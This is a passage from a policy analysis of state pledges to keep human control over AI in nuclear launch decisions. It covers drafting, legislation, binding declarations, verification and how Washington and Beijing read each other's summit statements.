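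"Meaningful human control" is the strictest of the four, but nobody has defined it. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia opposes the phrase in international agreements because it has no clear definition in international law. That objection is reasonable, since two governments could sign the same sentence and build different weapons. But Russia seems more troubled by words that let outsiders judge its weapons than by vague ones. It also objects to "predictability", "reliability" and "traceability", which engineers can at least partly measure, and it claims a "decisive role" for human judgment over its own nuclear weapons, although that phrase has no legal definition either.

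*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that "meaningful" and "appropriate" are useful even when undefined, because they direct attention to what the person actually does. That is a fair reason to use them in a debate, but in a pledge they do little to restrain the government that made it, because that government will decide what they mean.

### Is loose wording the price of agreement?

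Su and colleagues observe that the human-in-the-loop principle addresses accidental nuclear use without requiring nuclear powers to change their weapons or strategies. They infer that any rules these states accept soon will have to be similarly modest. The history of the texts gives this view some support. McGuire recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea of a promise odd in 2021, and that it got into the posture review almost because they had "bigger fish to fry". A sentence that listed forbidden software would have attracted more attention. Vaddi says Washington worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from China, and he counts it as a win that the same sentence appeared in both accounts of the Lima meeting.

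Loose wording was probably necessary for that agreement, but it wasn't enough on its own. Su and colleagues report that Russia was reluctant to negotiate a shared commitment among the five recognised nuclear powers. Saltini and Pan think the resulting texts create a false sense of security, and Kimball calls the principle necessary but "clearly insufficient".

The argument for vagueness applies mainly to joint statements. A government writing its own pledge has no partner to satisfy, so it can be exact. It may still want others to copy the pledge, and to serve both aims, Su and colleagues suggest that states share a general principle and add limits on particular systems. A single state could publish both, with a short first sentence that rivals can repeat and further sentences that bind only itself. Those further sentences could draw on Kimball, who suggests that states keep warning software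 physically disconnected from launch authority and keep AI out of the selection of nuclear targets.

### A drafting checklist

The drafter should settle six points before choosing any adjectives. The sample wording concerns nuclear launch.

| Point | What to settle | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Which event does the pledge rule out? | "We will not launch a nuclear weapon unless a person has ordered that launch." |
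| Actor | Who may give the order, and who replaces that person? | "Only the president, or a successor whom our law names, may give the order." |
| Stage | Does the promise cover warning and execution as well as the decision? | "An officer will examine the sensor data before a warning reaches the president, and officers will carry out the order." |
| Exceptions | Does it hold after the leaders are dead, after the first strike, and for machines without AI? | "This applies throughout a war and to every machine. An order given before an attack does not count." |
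| Duration | When does it end? | "This promise lasts for ten years." |
| Withdrawal | How may the state leave early? | "We will give twelve months' public notice before we withdraw." |

A government that leaves the duration and terms of withdrawal out of a pledge can later claim that it only ever meant "for now", so stating them can strengthen the pledge even though it may seem to weaken it. A notice period also gives a rival time to adjust, and it helps the state legally because a withdrawal on published terms is harder to call arbitrary.

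The sample wording would bar the relay but allow the ranking tool and the automatic recall. It would allow the classifier only if an officer also looked at the data. The target planner would remain disputed, because software that redirects a weapon arguably does part of the officers' job, so a state that cares about targeting would need to add a sentence about it. The rule on advance orders would require Britain to name its submarine commanders as people who may give the order, because they carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government. A state that plans to launch on warning may think it cannot spare the minutes the officer's check takes. If it would skip the check in a crisis, it should leave that requirement out of its pledge.

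## Backing the pledge so that breaking it costs something

Exact wording makes a breach easier to recognise, but it does not make the breach damaging to the state that commits it. For that, the state has to raise c, the damage it suffers from breaking its promise, or d, the chance that others find out. It can do some of this alone, through its own laws, a binding declaration to other states, or changes in how its forces buy, staff and check their systems. It can also undo any of these measures alone, so a rival will want to know how long that would take and who would notice.

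### What section 1638 requires

Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act has two parts, which AGORA reproduces in full. In the first, Congress gives its opinion that AI could strengthen early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and improve the modelling of stored warheads, provided that the military takes care not to expose its most critical systems. The second states a national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether in how the weapons work, how orders are checked or the human actions needed to carry out a president's decision.

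In this section, Congress stated a national policy but did not forbid any act, limit spending, define a safeguard, ask for reports or set a penalty. An officer who connected an automatic launch relay would be contradicting that policy, but an auditor would have no clear rule to apply. The wording is too weak to support Encode's announcement that the section kept final authorisation "firmly under human control".

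Section 1638 does have the advantage of being a statute, so President Trump could not have repealed it with one sentence of a memorandum, as he cancelled Biden's AI rules in June 2026. Legislators can also quote it. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu wrote to Trump that AI must not weaken nuclear safeguards or remove people from decisions on nuclear use, and said this principle already governed American policy, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). A hostile committee could quote the section to an official at a hearing, which would impose a small audience cost if the committee learned of the breach.

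### The Markey–Lieu bill

Markey and Lieu had tried for a real prohibition in the spring of 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) would have barred the government from spending money to use an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select targets for a launch, without "meaningful human control". Most people who use that phrase leave it undefined, but the bill defined it as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. The bill also tied the term "autonomous weapons system" to the definition in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on the day of enactment, so a later rewrite of the directive could not have narrowed the ban.

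Among the imaginary systems in the wording grid, the bill would have barred the target planner and probably the relay, although a lawyer could argue that a relay only passes on orders for targets people chose earlier. It would have allowed the warning classifier and the ranking tool. The bill covered only use, so the Pentagon could have built an automatic launcher and kept it switched off.

A spending ban raises c because it puts officials at personal risk. Knowingly violating one can be a crime under the Antideficiency Act, and agencies must report violations to Congress. Prosecutions seem to be practically unknown, but programme managers rarely want to risk being prosecuted. The 1985 ban on anti-satellite tests kept the air force from finishing its missile, and the air force gave up the programme in 1988.

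The House version of the Markey–Lieu bill had 20 Democratic and five Republican co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). LegiScan's *US SB1394* (2023) shows that the bill did not advance beyond referral to the armed services and foreign affairs committees, and AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) lists it as defunct.

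Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, argued that passing the bill would build confidence with China without any concession on Taiwan, which Beijing had made a condition for talks. She called such a law "essential but insufficient". The case for it is reasonable, since the United States would give up nothing it says it wants. But Guerra describes the bill as requiring human oversight of every process that informs a launch, and the operative clause, which a rival's lawyers would read, did not go that far.

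The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee revived the idea by including the launch ban in its June 2026 defence bill, but left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that month. The new text is therefore weaker on targeting than the 2023 bill.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that the bill would write Directive 3000.09 into law, in effect overriding Trump's order to rewrite the directive. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. Senator Mark Kelly, who sponsored the provision, voted against the bill because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's conduct over Iran. A restraint clause in a bill that large can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to restraint. By mid-October the House had passed its version,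 but the full Senate had not yet passed the committee's, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

No other nuclear-armed state appears to have a law on AI and nuclear launch. Under France's defence code, the president gives the order to use nuclear weapons and the chief of the defence staff ensures that it is carried out, but those rules predate current concern about AI and do not restrict the software that advises either of them. New Zealand's nuclear-free act of 1987 is a better example of a law that plainly punishes a breach, since a citizen who helps to make or acquire a nuclear weapon can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The act was easy to pass because New Zealand did not want such weapons.

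### How France bound itself in 1974

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests over the South Pacific. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and did not take part in the proceedings. Between June and October 1974 the French president, his office and his foreign and defence ministers said publicly several times that France's atmospheric tests that summer would be its last.

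That December the court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements had created a legal obligation towards all states. It reasoned that if a government publicly limits its own freedom and intends to be bound, it must keep its word in good faith, because others are entitled to rely on it. No other state had to reply or give anything in return for the pledge to be binding, and France could not claim to have kept an arbitrary power to reconsider. The court declined to rule on whether the tests were legal, since Australia and New Zealand already had what they wanted.

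Critics have long doubted that French ministers meant to accept a legal duty when they spoke to journalists, and the court's finding that they did let it avoid deciding a very awkward case. The court was more careful in 1986, when a chamber refused to hold Mali to a remark its president had made to the press about a border dispute with Burkina Faso. The chamber said the two countries could have signed an ordinary agreement, whereas France in 1974 could bind itself towards the whole world only by declaration.

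In 1995 France announced a new series of underground nuclear tests, and New Zealand asked the court to reopen the case. The court refused by twelve votes to three because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests, which France had stopped as promised.

The International Law Commission's guiding principles of 2006 call for a narrow reading of such promises. They also allow officials below the rank of foreign minister to bind a state within their own field if it has authorised them, so a defence minister's pledge on AI might be binding. Under the principles, lawyers judging whether a withdrawal was arbitrary may consider whether circumstances have changed fundamentally, and a government could argue that a rival's automated arsenal was such a change.

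Governments have mostly worded their AI pledges so that these rules do not apply to them. Affirming a need or describing existing policy does not show an intention to take on an obligation to other states. This wording is partly diplomatic habit, but it also suits governments that may later want to call their promises goodwill gestures, as Russia did.

A state that wants its pledge to be legally binding can follow Egypt's example. In April 1957, after nationalising the Suez Canal, Egypt published a declaration on how it would run the canal, described it as an international instrument containing obligations, and registered it with the United Nations. In July it accepted the International Court's jurisdiction over certain disputes about the declaration. A nuclear power could do the same with a one-sentence promise about launching nuclear weapons.

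None of the five recognised nuclear powers seems likely to let the International Court of Justice rule on such a pledge. China, France, Russia and the United States do not accept the court's general jurisdiction, and in 2017 Britain excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four also consent. Without a court, making the pledge legally binding adds to c mainly by giving other governments a stronger complaint. Allies might care about that, but a rival that has just discovered an automated launch system will worry more about the threat than about whether the system is legal.

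### Applying signalling theory to AI

In 2023 CSET, the Georgetown research centre, published *Decoding Intentions*, the first attempt to work out what costly signals would look like in AI policy. It used the fourfold scheme that also separates tying hands from sunk costs:

- public pledges, UN votes and promises to test models tie hands;
- licensing rules and large test facilities are sunk costs;
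- long-term verification and accounting for AI chips in data centres are installment costs;
- investment in models whose reasoning people can follow is a reducible cost, because it may later pay for itself.

CSET then studied three cases: military AI, American promotion of "democratic" AI, and private companies' release of large language models. It warned that by tying AI to democratic values, Washington risked alienating partners who do not share them, and being accused of hypocrisy if it fell short. CSET also cautioned that companies weigh costs differently from governments, that some signals are unintentional, and that openness can conflict with security. It recommended testing signals in tabletop exercises and in talks with rivals.

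The scheme is useful for sorting measures, but an expensive measure can still reveal nothing about whether a government intends restraint. The White House memorandum of June 2026, for example, orders a test range for national security uses of AI. A government that wants autonomous weapons needs them to work, so it will pay for testing as readily as a restrained one. CSET's first category is also doubtful, because a pledge or a vote ties a government's hands only if somebody punishes the breach, and the experiments on broken promises of restraint found little sign that voters do.

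Takei and colleagues, Yoder, and Patell and Guest have since filled in parts of the theory, but none of them observed how a real rival government responded to a pledge on AI.

### Directives, contracts and budgets

A published directive lets outsiders compare what a military does with a stated standard, and it gives officers a reason to refuse an improper order. But the government that issued it can easily change it. The June memorandum also states that it creates no right anyone could enforce against the government in court, a standard clause in such orders.

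Procurement rules are harder to reverse than directives because they affect what gets built. An official can revoke a directive with a signature, but changing equipment takes engineers and months of work. A ministry could refuse to buy warning software that can exchange data with the launch network, or require a switch that only a person can close. The United States began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons in the 1960s and described them publicly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would do the same.

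Current American procurement rules partly help and partly hinder a pledge of restraint. Under the June memorandum, AI for national security must be "controllable", meaning that somebody can monitor and correct it. But the new policy also says that no supplier may be able to disable a system, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report them to two of the president's assistants. The memorandum does not require them to tell Congress, so foreign observers would probably never hear of an exception.

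Budgets are harder to fake than promises. If a pledge requires an officer to examine sensor data before a warning reaches the president, the state has to pay for officers. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or at least five once they take leave. Ten such desks need about 50 officers, plus instructors, housing and a promotion ladder. If a government kept the pledge on paper but cut the posts to 15, most of the desks would be empty for most of the week. Someone might notice the cut in an open budget, but China publishes too little detail for the same check.

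### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants every nuclear-armed state to have independent experts regularly examine its weapons and the systems around them for ways that an accident, an error or an unauthorised person could cause a launch. The United States held such a review in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022.

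NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* explains why the older review method needs to change. AI weakens the method's assumptions that systems behave largely as designed, that people make the important judgements, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before the forces rely on it. AI can also affect a decision from outside the command system, through intelligence analysis or cyber operations, and a review limited to launch equipment would miss those effects.

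A review raises d inside the government because people with clearances, whose careers don't depend on the system, look for breaches. It raises d less for rivals, who can see only who sat on the panel, when it reported and what its public summary contained. They have to trust the government about the rest, and a government that dislikes the findings can classify them or not appoint another panel. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that turning human control into operational safeguards takes cooperative agreements. That seems right for proving to a rival that the safeguards are in place, but a state can install them without an agreement.

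| Measure | What it adds | How the state can undo it | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement in law | Words for critics to quote | Repeal, or simple neglect | Repeal only |
| Ban on spending | Legal risk for officials | A new law, or an exception in a later defence bill | The new text |
| Binding declaration | A legal complaint for other states | Withdrawal on its own terms | The notice of withdrawal |
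| Published directive | A standard to compare with conduct | One signature | The new version, if it is public |
| Procurement rule | Delay, if the restraint is in the hardware | New contracts and a refit | Some contracts; rarely the refit |
| Fail-safe review | Insiders who look for a breach | Not appointing the next panel | A missed date |
| Paid posts | People whom the pledge requires | The next budget | Cuts, where budgets are detailed |

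### Software a rival cannot inspect

All these measures work poorly when a restraint exists only in code or in standing orders. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that some weapons can already act alone and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. A commander could quickly drop that requirement without visibly changing the aircraft.

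Even after a weapon is used in battle, people who study the aftermath may disagree about whether a person or the weapon chose the targets. UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had attacked retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputed this.

An outsider therefore has to watch the people around the software. Training is a good place to start, because a force that means to keep operators in charge must teach them to reject the machine's advice, and courses leave behind manuals, instructors and graduates. Foreign intelligence services can also listen for radio traffic between operators and drones during exercises. If a unit regularly practises with its links jammed and the drones go on attacking, it is preparing to fight without operators. The number of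 drones per operator is a rougher indication, since one person may be able to approve each strike by three drones but almost certainly not by 300.

Leaks can be fast. Vincent reported on an internal Pentagon memo about the new Autonomous Warfare Command two days after it was dated. But the memo concerned deadlines, not targeting software, and journalists rarely see comparable Chinese documents. Defectors can reveal more, but slowly. Pasechnik reached Britain 17 years after Moscow signed the treaty that his institute was violating.

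Japan's experience shows how long a democracy can keep breaking a pledge. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced in 1967 that Japan would not possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. For years, Japanese governments tacitly let American warships bring nuclear weapons into port. A retired American admiral said so in 1974, as did a former ambassador in 1981, but the Japanese government denied it until an official panel confirmed the tacit agreement in 2010.

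Several weak sources of evidence can together make a breach much more likely to be exposed. Suppose that leaks, defectors and staffing records each have a 5 per cent chance a year of exposing a breach, independently of one another. Together they have about a 14 per cent chance in one year and 37 per cent over three, which is above the 30 per cent at which cheating was no longer worthwhile in the earlier example. This helps against a system that runs for years, but not against a government that keeps its promise until a crisis and changes the settings that week. A state could raise these odds on its own by protecting officials who report a breach to the legislature, publishing its staffing figures or inviting foreign observers to exercises. It would give up some secrecy, and its own security services would object.

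### Noticing that a pledge is being abandoned

A government that no longer wants its pledge seldom says so. It is more likely to weaken the pledge's supports first, and most of those are easier to see than the software. It may drop a phrase from a new edition of the wording, withdraw an order, or cut funding for the office that does the testing. Plans to reorganise can also become visible early. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Senate committee had proposed a command for robotic and autonomous systems in June 2026, more than three months before the defense secretary announced one.

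Each sign also has an innocent explanation, so a watcher should ask how often it would appear if the government still meant to keep its pledge. Suppose she puts the chance that the government is abandoning the pledge at 10 per cent, and each sign is twice as likely to appear if it is than if it isn't. One sign raises her estimate to 18 per cent, and three independent signs raise it to 47 per cent.

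In 2026 the United States dropped "all actions critical to" from its nuclear promise, rescinded the order that enforced the promise inside the government, and proposed to cut its weapons-testing office by two-thirds. An observer who treated these as three independent signs that the administration had changed its mind about nuclear launch would be too alarmed, because its desire to adopt AI faster and cut what it regarded as bureaucracy could by itself explain the last two. Something the general push for speed does not explain, such as the removal of officers from a warning centre, would be stronger evidence.

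## How Washington and Beijing read each other's statements

American and Chinese analysts trying to judge whether the other government will restrain its use of AI have little evidence except official accounts of meetings between the two presidents. The presidents discussed the subject in Lima in November 2024 and at three meetings in 2026. Each government wrote its own account, so a promise that appears in both is better evidence than one that appears in only one.

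| Meeting | American side | Chinese side | Confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; prudence in military AI | The same, although the shorter of two texts omits military AI | Both points |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks between the governments on AI, according to press reports | An "important consensus" on AI, with no details | A wish to keep talking |
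| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue, a channel for incidents and a new name for AI | The dialogue and the channel; "respect" for the American choice of name | The dialogue and the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions, according to the treasury secretary | AI always under human control, as a proposal by Xi | Nothing about military decisions |

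### China's reluctance before Lima

Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, the press predicted that they would agree to keep AI out of nuclear command. They agreed only that their officials would discuss the risks of AI. At those talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their industry. In July China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

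That summer Tarun Chhabra, the director of technology at the US National Security Council, said that autonomous systems should not get "near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that every country should sign up to this. The White House had disclosed that China refused. Experts consulted by GZERO Media were less alarmed, saying that China had already signalled at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided a direct official statement about nuclear launch.

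Beijing does not appear to have explained its refusal in detail. It wanted a no-first-use treaty and may have been bargaining for one, since a separate promise on AI would have let Washington look responsible without giving up first use. Lora Saalman, an American specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, suggested a military reason in 2018. She argued that Chinese strategists worry less than Americans about false alarms and more about missing a real attack, because a stealthy strike on a small arsenal might leave China with little to fire back. A government with that fear would want AI in its warning systems, so it would be wary of the American promise, which covers the actions that inform a president's decision as well as the decision itself.

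Saalman's explanation fits the outcome at Lima better than the bargaining explanation. China accepted human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and published accounts contain no American concession on first use.

### Two Chinese texts on Lima

The White House reported that the presidents, meeting in Lima, had affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety. It then gave the sentence on nuclear weapons and added that both leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

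China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts of the meeting. It posted the shorter one, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), at 8.28 a.m. on 17 November. That account includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but does not mention AI risks or military AI. At 12.04 p.m. the ministry's spokesperson posted a fuller version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which covers both topics in almost the same words as the American text.

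An analyst who read only the ministry's shorter text would have concluded that China refused to endorse caution in military AI. The difference in verbs between the two governments' statements probably means nothing. The White House wrote that the presidents "affirmed" the need for human control, while the ministry wrote "stressed" in its shorter text and "affirmed" in its longer one. One article attributes the words "instead of AI" to the Chinese account, but neither English version contains them. They may come from a translation of a Chinese-language version. They are still a poor basis for arguing that Beijing deliberately left out automation that follows fixed rules.

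Both governments accompanied their shared sentence on AI and nuclear weapons with complaints about each other. Biden raised concerns about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, and Xi answered that there was no evidence of any. Xi also told Biden that trust would suffer if the United States "always says one thing but does another", and he criticised the American policy of "small yard, high fences", which tightly restricts exports of a few advanced technologies. A commentator for the Lowy Institute thought the American account largely repeated the previous year's, except for the nuclear sentence. The commentator connected that sentence to Russia's nuclear threats, whereas Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented it as a statement about AI.

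### How each side explained the agreement

When reporters asked how imminent the danger was, Sullivan said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He was concerned about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in this field. He described the agreed sentence as a place to start. When a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position since refusing to sign the Seoul text in September, he replied that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now had it, and left the reporters "to fill in the gaps".

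Washington learned little about Chinese launch procedures, by Sullivan's account, but it learned more about Chinese diplomacy. Four months after suspending arms control talks, Beijing agreed to a sentence about nuclear weapons without getting a public concession on Taiwan, computer chips or no first use. Sullivan was careful to call this nuclear risk reduction rather than arms control, which he defined as limits on the number and location of a state's weapons. That distinction probably made the sentence easier for Beijing to accept.

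Some press coverage was less careful. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) called the agreement a "big victory" for Biden and reported that humans would make any decision to deploy nuclear weapons. The presidents had affirmed the need for human control, without promising it, and only over the decision to use the weapons. The available texts suggest that China changed mainly what it was willing to say, but readers who remembered reports that it had not signed in Seoul could have concluded that its policy had reversed in ten weeks.

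The Chinese spokesperson listed the sentence among the meeting's "common understandings" and did not present it as a new policy. This fits Brookings' view that each government had already decided on the restraint and negotiated only the announcement. The timing is weak evidence of China's motives. Biden had two months left in office, and Sullivan admitted he had no assurance that the next administration would carry out anything agreed at Lima. Beijing may have liked that, but it had as much reason to wait for Trump as to settle with Biden.

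### The road to the Beijing summit

AI was a minor subject when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) listed AI alongside telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease as an area with good potential for joint work.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president since 2017. The leaders discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On the day Trump left, Will Todman, hosting CSIS's *What did the Trump-Xi Summit Achieve?* (2026), noted that the two sides' accounts highlighted different issues. China's foreign ministry announced a series of "new common understandings", according to The Express Tribune's *Xi, Trump agree to strengthen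 communication, coordination on international, regional issues* (2026). In July, ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, but Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) gives no details of it.

Analysts had little text to interpret, so they mostly discussed motives. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) read Xi's new phrase for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability", as a way to buy time and head off American tariffs and export controls. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found the underlying competition unchanged and expected future meetings to test each side's commitments. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from a centre at China's Fudan University, was more hopeful,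 arguing that the summit had helped to put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, thought the new efforts to build institutions were among the summit's most profound results, though they attracted little attention.

These readings are compatible, since a government can want both more time and a working channel. Beijing also had to interpret mixed American actions. The United States had eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, but kept strict limits on the best ones. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo around the time of the summit that Chinese groups were running "industrial-scale" operations to steal American firms' most advanced AI.

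According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared that China was pulling ahead, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls anyway, which it did in November. Their claim about motive is doubtful, because the Trump administration had a more direct reason to talk. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July could have happened to organisations in either country.

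### What each president heard in Washington

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI and reject any global mechanism to control it. Two days later, on the morning Xi arrived at the White House, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also".

Xi took a different position in public the same day. He said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and should always keep its development under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasted this openness to limits with Trump's long opposition to them. It also noted China's complaint that American semiconductor export controls hold back its companies.

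China's foreign ministry published its account of the talks first, and for about a day it was the only official record of Trump's view. Stan (2026) quotes it at length in *‘Always under human control’*. According to the ministry, Xi told Trump that the right course was "to draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", and that AI "must be kept under human control". The ministry also claimed that Trump said AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. Earlier that month Trump had called fears about AI a hoax, though he may have been more polite in the Oval Office than online.

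Each government described the other's president as agreeing with its own position. Trump said that Xi wanted no new limits, and the Chinese ministry said that Trump wanted more cooperation. Such second-hand statements are much weaker evidence of a leader's position than what he says in his own name.

The US government released its results late on 25 September in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes passages that set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had negotiated on the channel the weekend before. China confirmed the channel, and according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI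 safety channel* (2026), both governments announced on 26 September that they would create it and speed up work on military crisis communications.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the hotline or what each side would have to tell the other. A hotline restrains neither government, but it could make a restraint pledge easier to keep, because a country hit by a runaway AI system could ask whether anyone had ordered the attack before deciding how to respond. The answer would be more useful if the other government had already promised that its systems do not start attacks by themselves.

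Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump had said the same month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

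### The dispute over "super intelligence"

The White House also announced in September that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Asked about this the next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China "respects" the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson neither said that China had adopted the term nor accused the White House of misreporting the talks.

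Chinese practice since then suggests that Beijing did not adopt it. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the Shenzhen meeting in November, Xi uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. Only Trump uses *chaoji zhineng*, "super intelligence", which he lists with farm goods and energy as an area for cooperation. Xinhua's English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not include Trump's remark.

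The meaning of "super intelligence" matters if either government uses the term in a pledge. In Washington it now covers all AI, including the software in an ordinary drone. Elsewhere, in both Chinese and English, it usually means a machine far more capable than people. If the United States promised that "super intelligence" would never start a major attack, a Chinese lawyer could reasonably ask whether the promise covered any existing weapon, and an American lawyer could ask the same about a Chinese promise that used the American term. A drafter can avoid the problem by defining the term in one sentence, or by leaving it out and describing what a machine may not do.

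### Does any Chinese text confirm the Shenzhen understanding?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Pacific economies. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". That phrase leaves out most of what drones and cyber weapons do. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip and, according to AsiaOne, added that competition over AI would not affect it.

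No Chinese text appears to confirm what he said. Xinhua's Chinese and English reports both say Xi proposed that the two countries communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". They do not mention military decisions or say that the leaders agreed to Xi's proposal. They do report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

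Beijing's silence is not a denial, since the ministry's shorter text on Lima also left out military AI even though Xi had agreed to the sentence. The ministry added the missing point within four hours that time, but more than two weeks have now passed without such an addition.

An analyst can estimate how much Beijing's silence should change her confidence in Bessent's account, as these invented figures show. Suppose she first thought it 70 per cent likely that Bessent was right in substance, and 60 per cent likely that Beijing would have confirmed a real agreement by now. The lack of confirmation lowers her first estimate to 48 per cent. But Beijing does not appear to have corrected him either. If she thinks there was a 50 per cent chance that it would have corrected a false report, her estimate rises to 65 per cent. That chance may have been lower, because Beijing's polite answer about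 "super intelligence" suggests that it avoids contradicting Trump in public. If it was 25 per cent, her estimate rises only to 55 per cent. With any of these figures, she should treat the Shenzhen understanding as unconfirmed and the Lima sentence as established.

### How Americans read Chinese pledges

American sceptics make three main criticisms of Chinese promises on AI: they are propaganda, their definitions exclude real weapons, and China's armed forces do not act in line with them. Each criticism needs its own evidence, because a promise can be good publicity and still be sincere.

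Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, made the case in 2018 for reading China's position as propaganda, days after China offered to support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. She described the position as strategic ambiguity and pointed out that the People's Liberation Army treats law as a tool for fighting an opponent. Her suspicion was reasonable, because the offer put pressure on the United States without limiting any Chinese programme. It applies less well to Lima, where both governments adopted the same sentence and could claim the same credit. Xi's repeated calls in 2026 for human control probably both appeal to countries that want rules for AI and suit a party leadership that dislikes any power it does not control.

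The charge about definitions is the best supported because anyone can check it against the text. China's description of the weapons it would ban does not cover a weapon with an off switch.

Evidence about conduct is mixed. In 2021 Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment, which included autonomous vehicles and software for reconnaissance and target recognition. The contracts support the view that China wants autonomous weapons, which it has never promised to forgo, but provide little evidence about nuclear launch.

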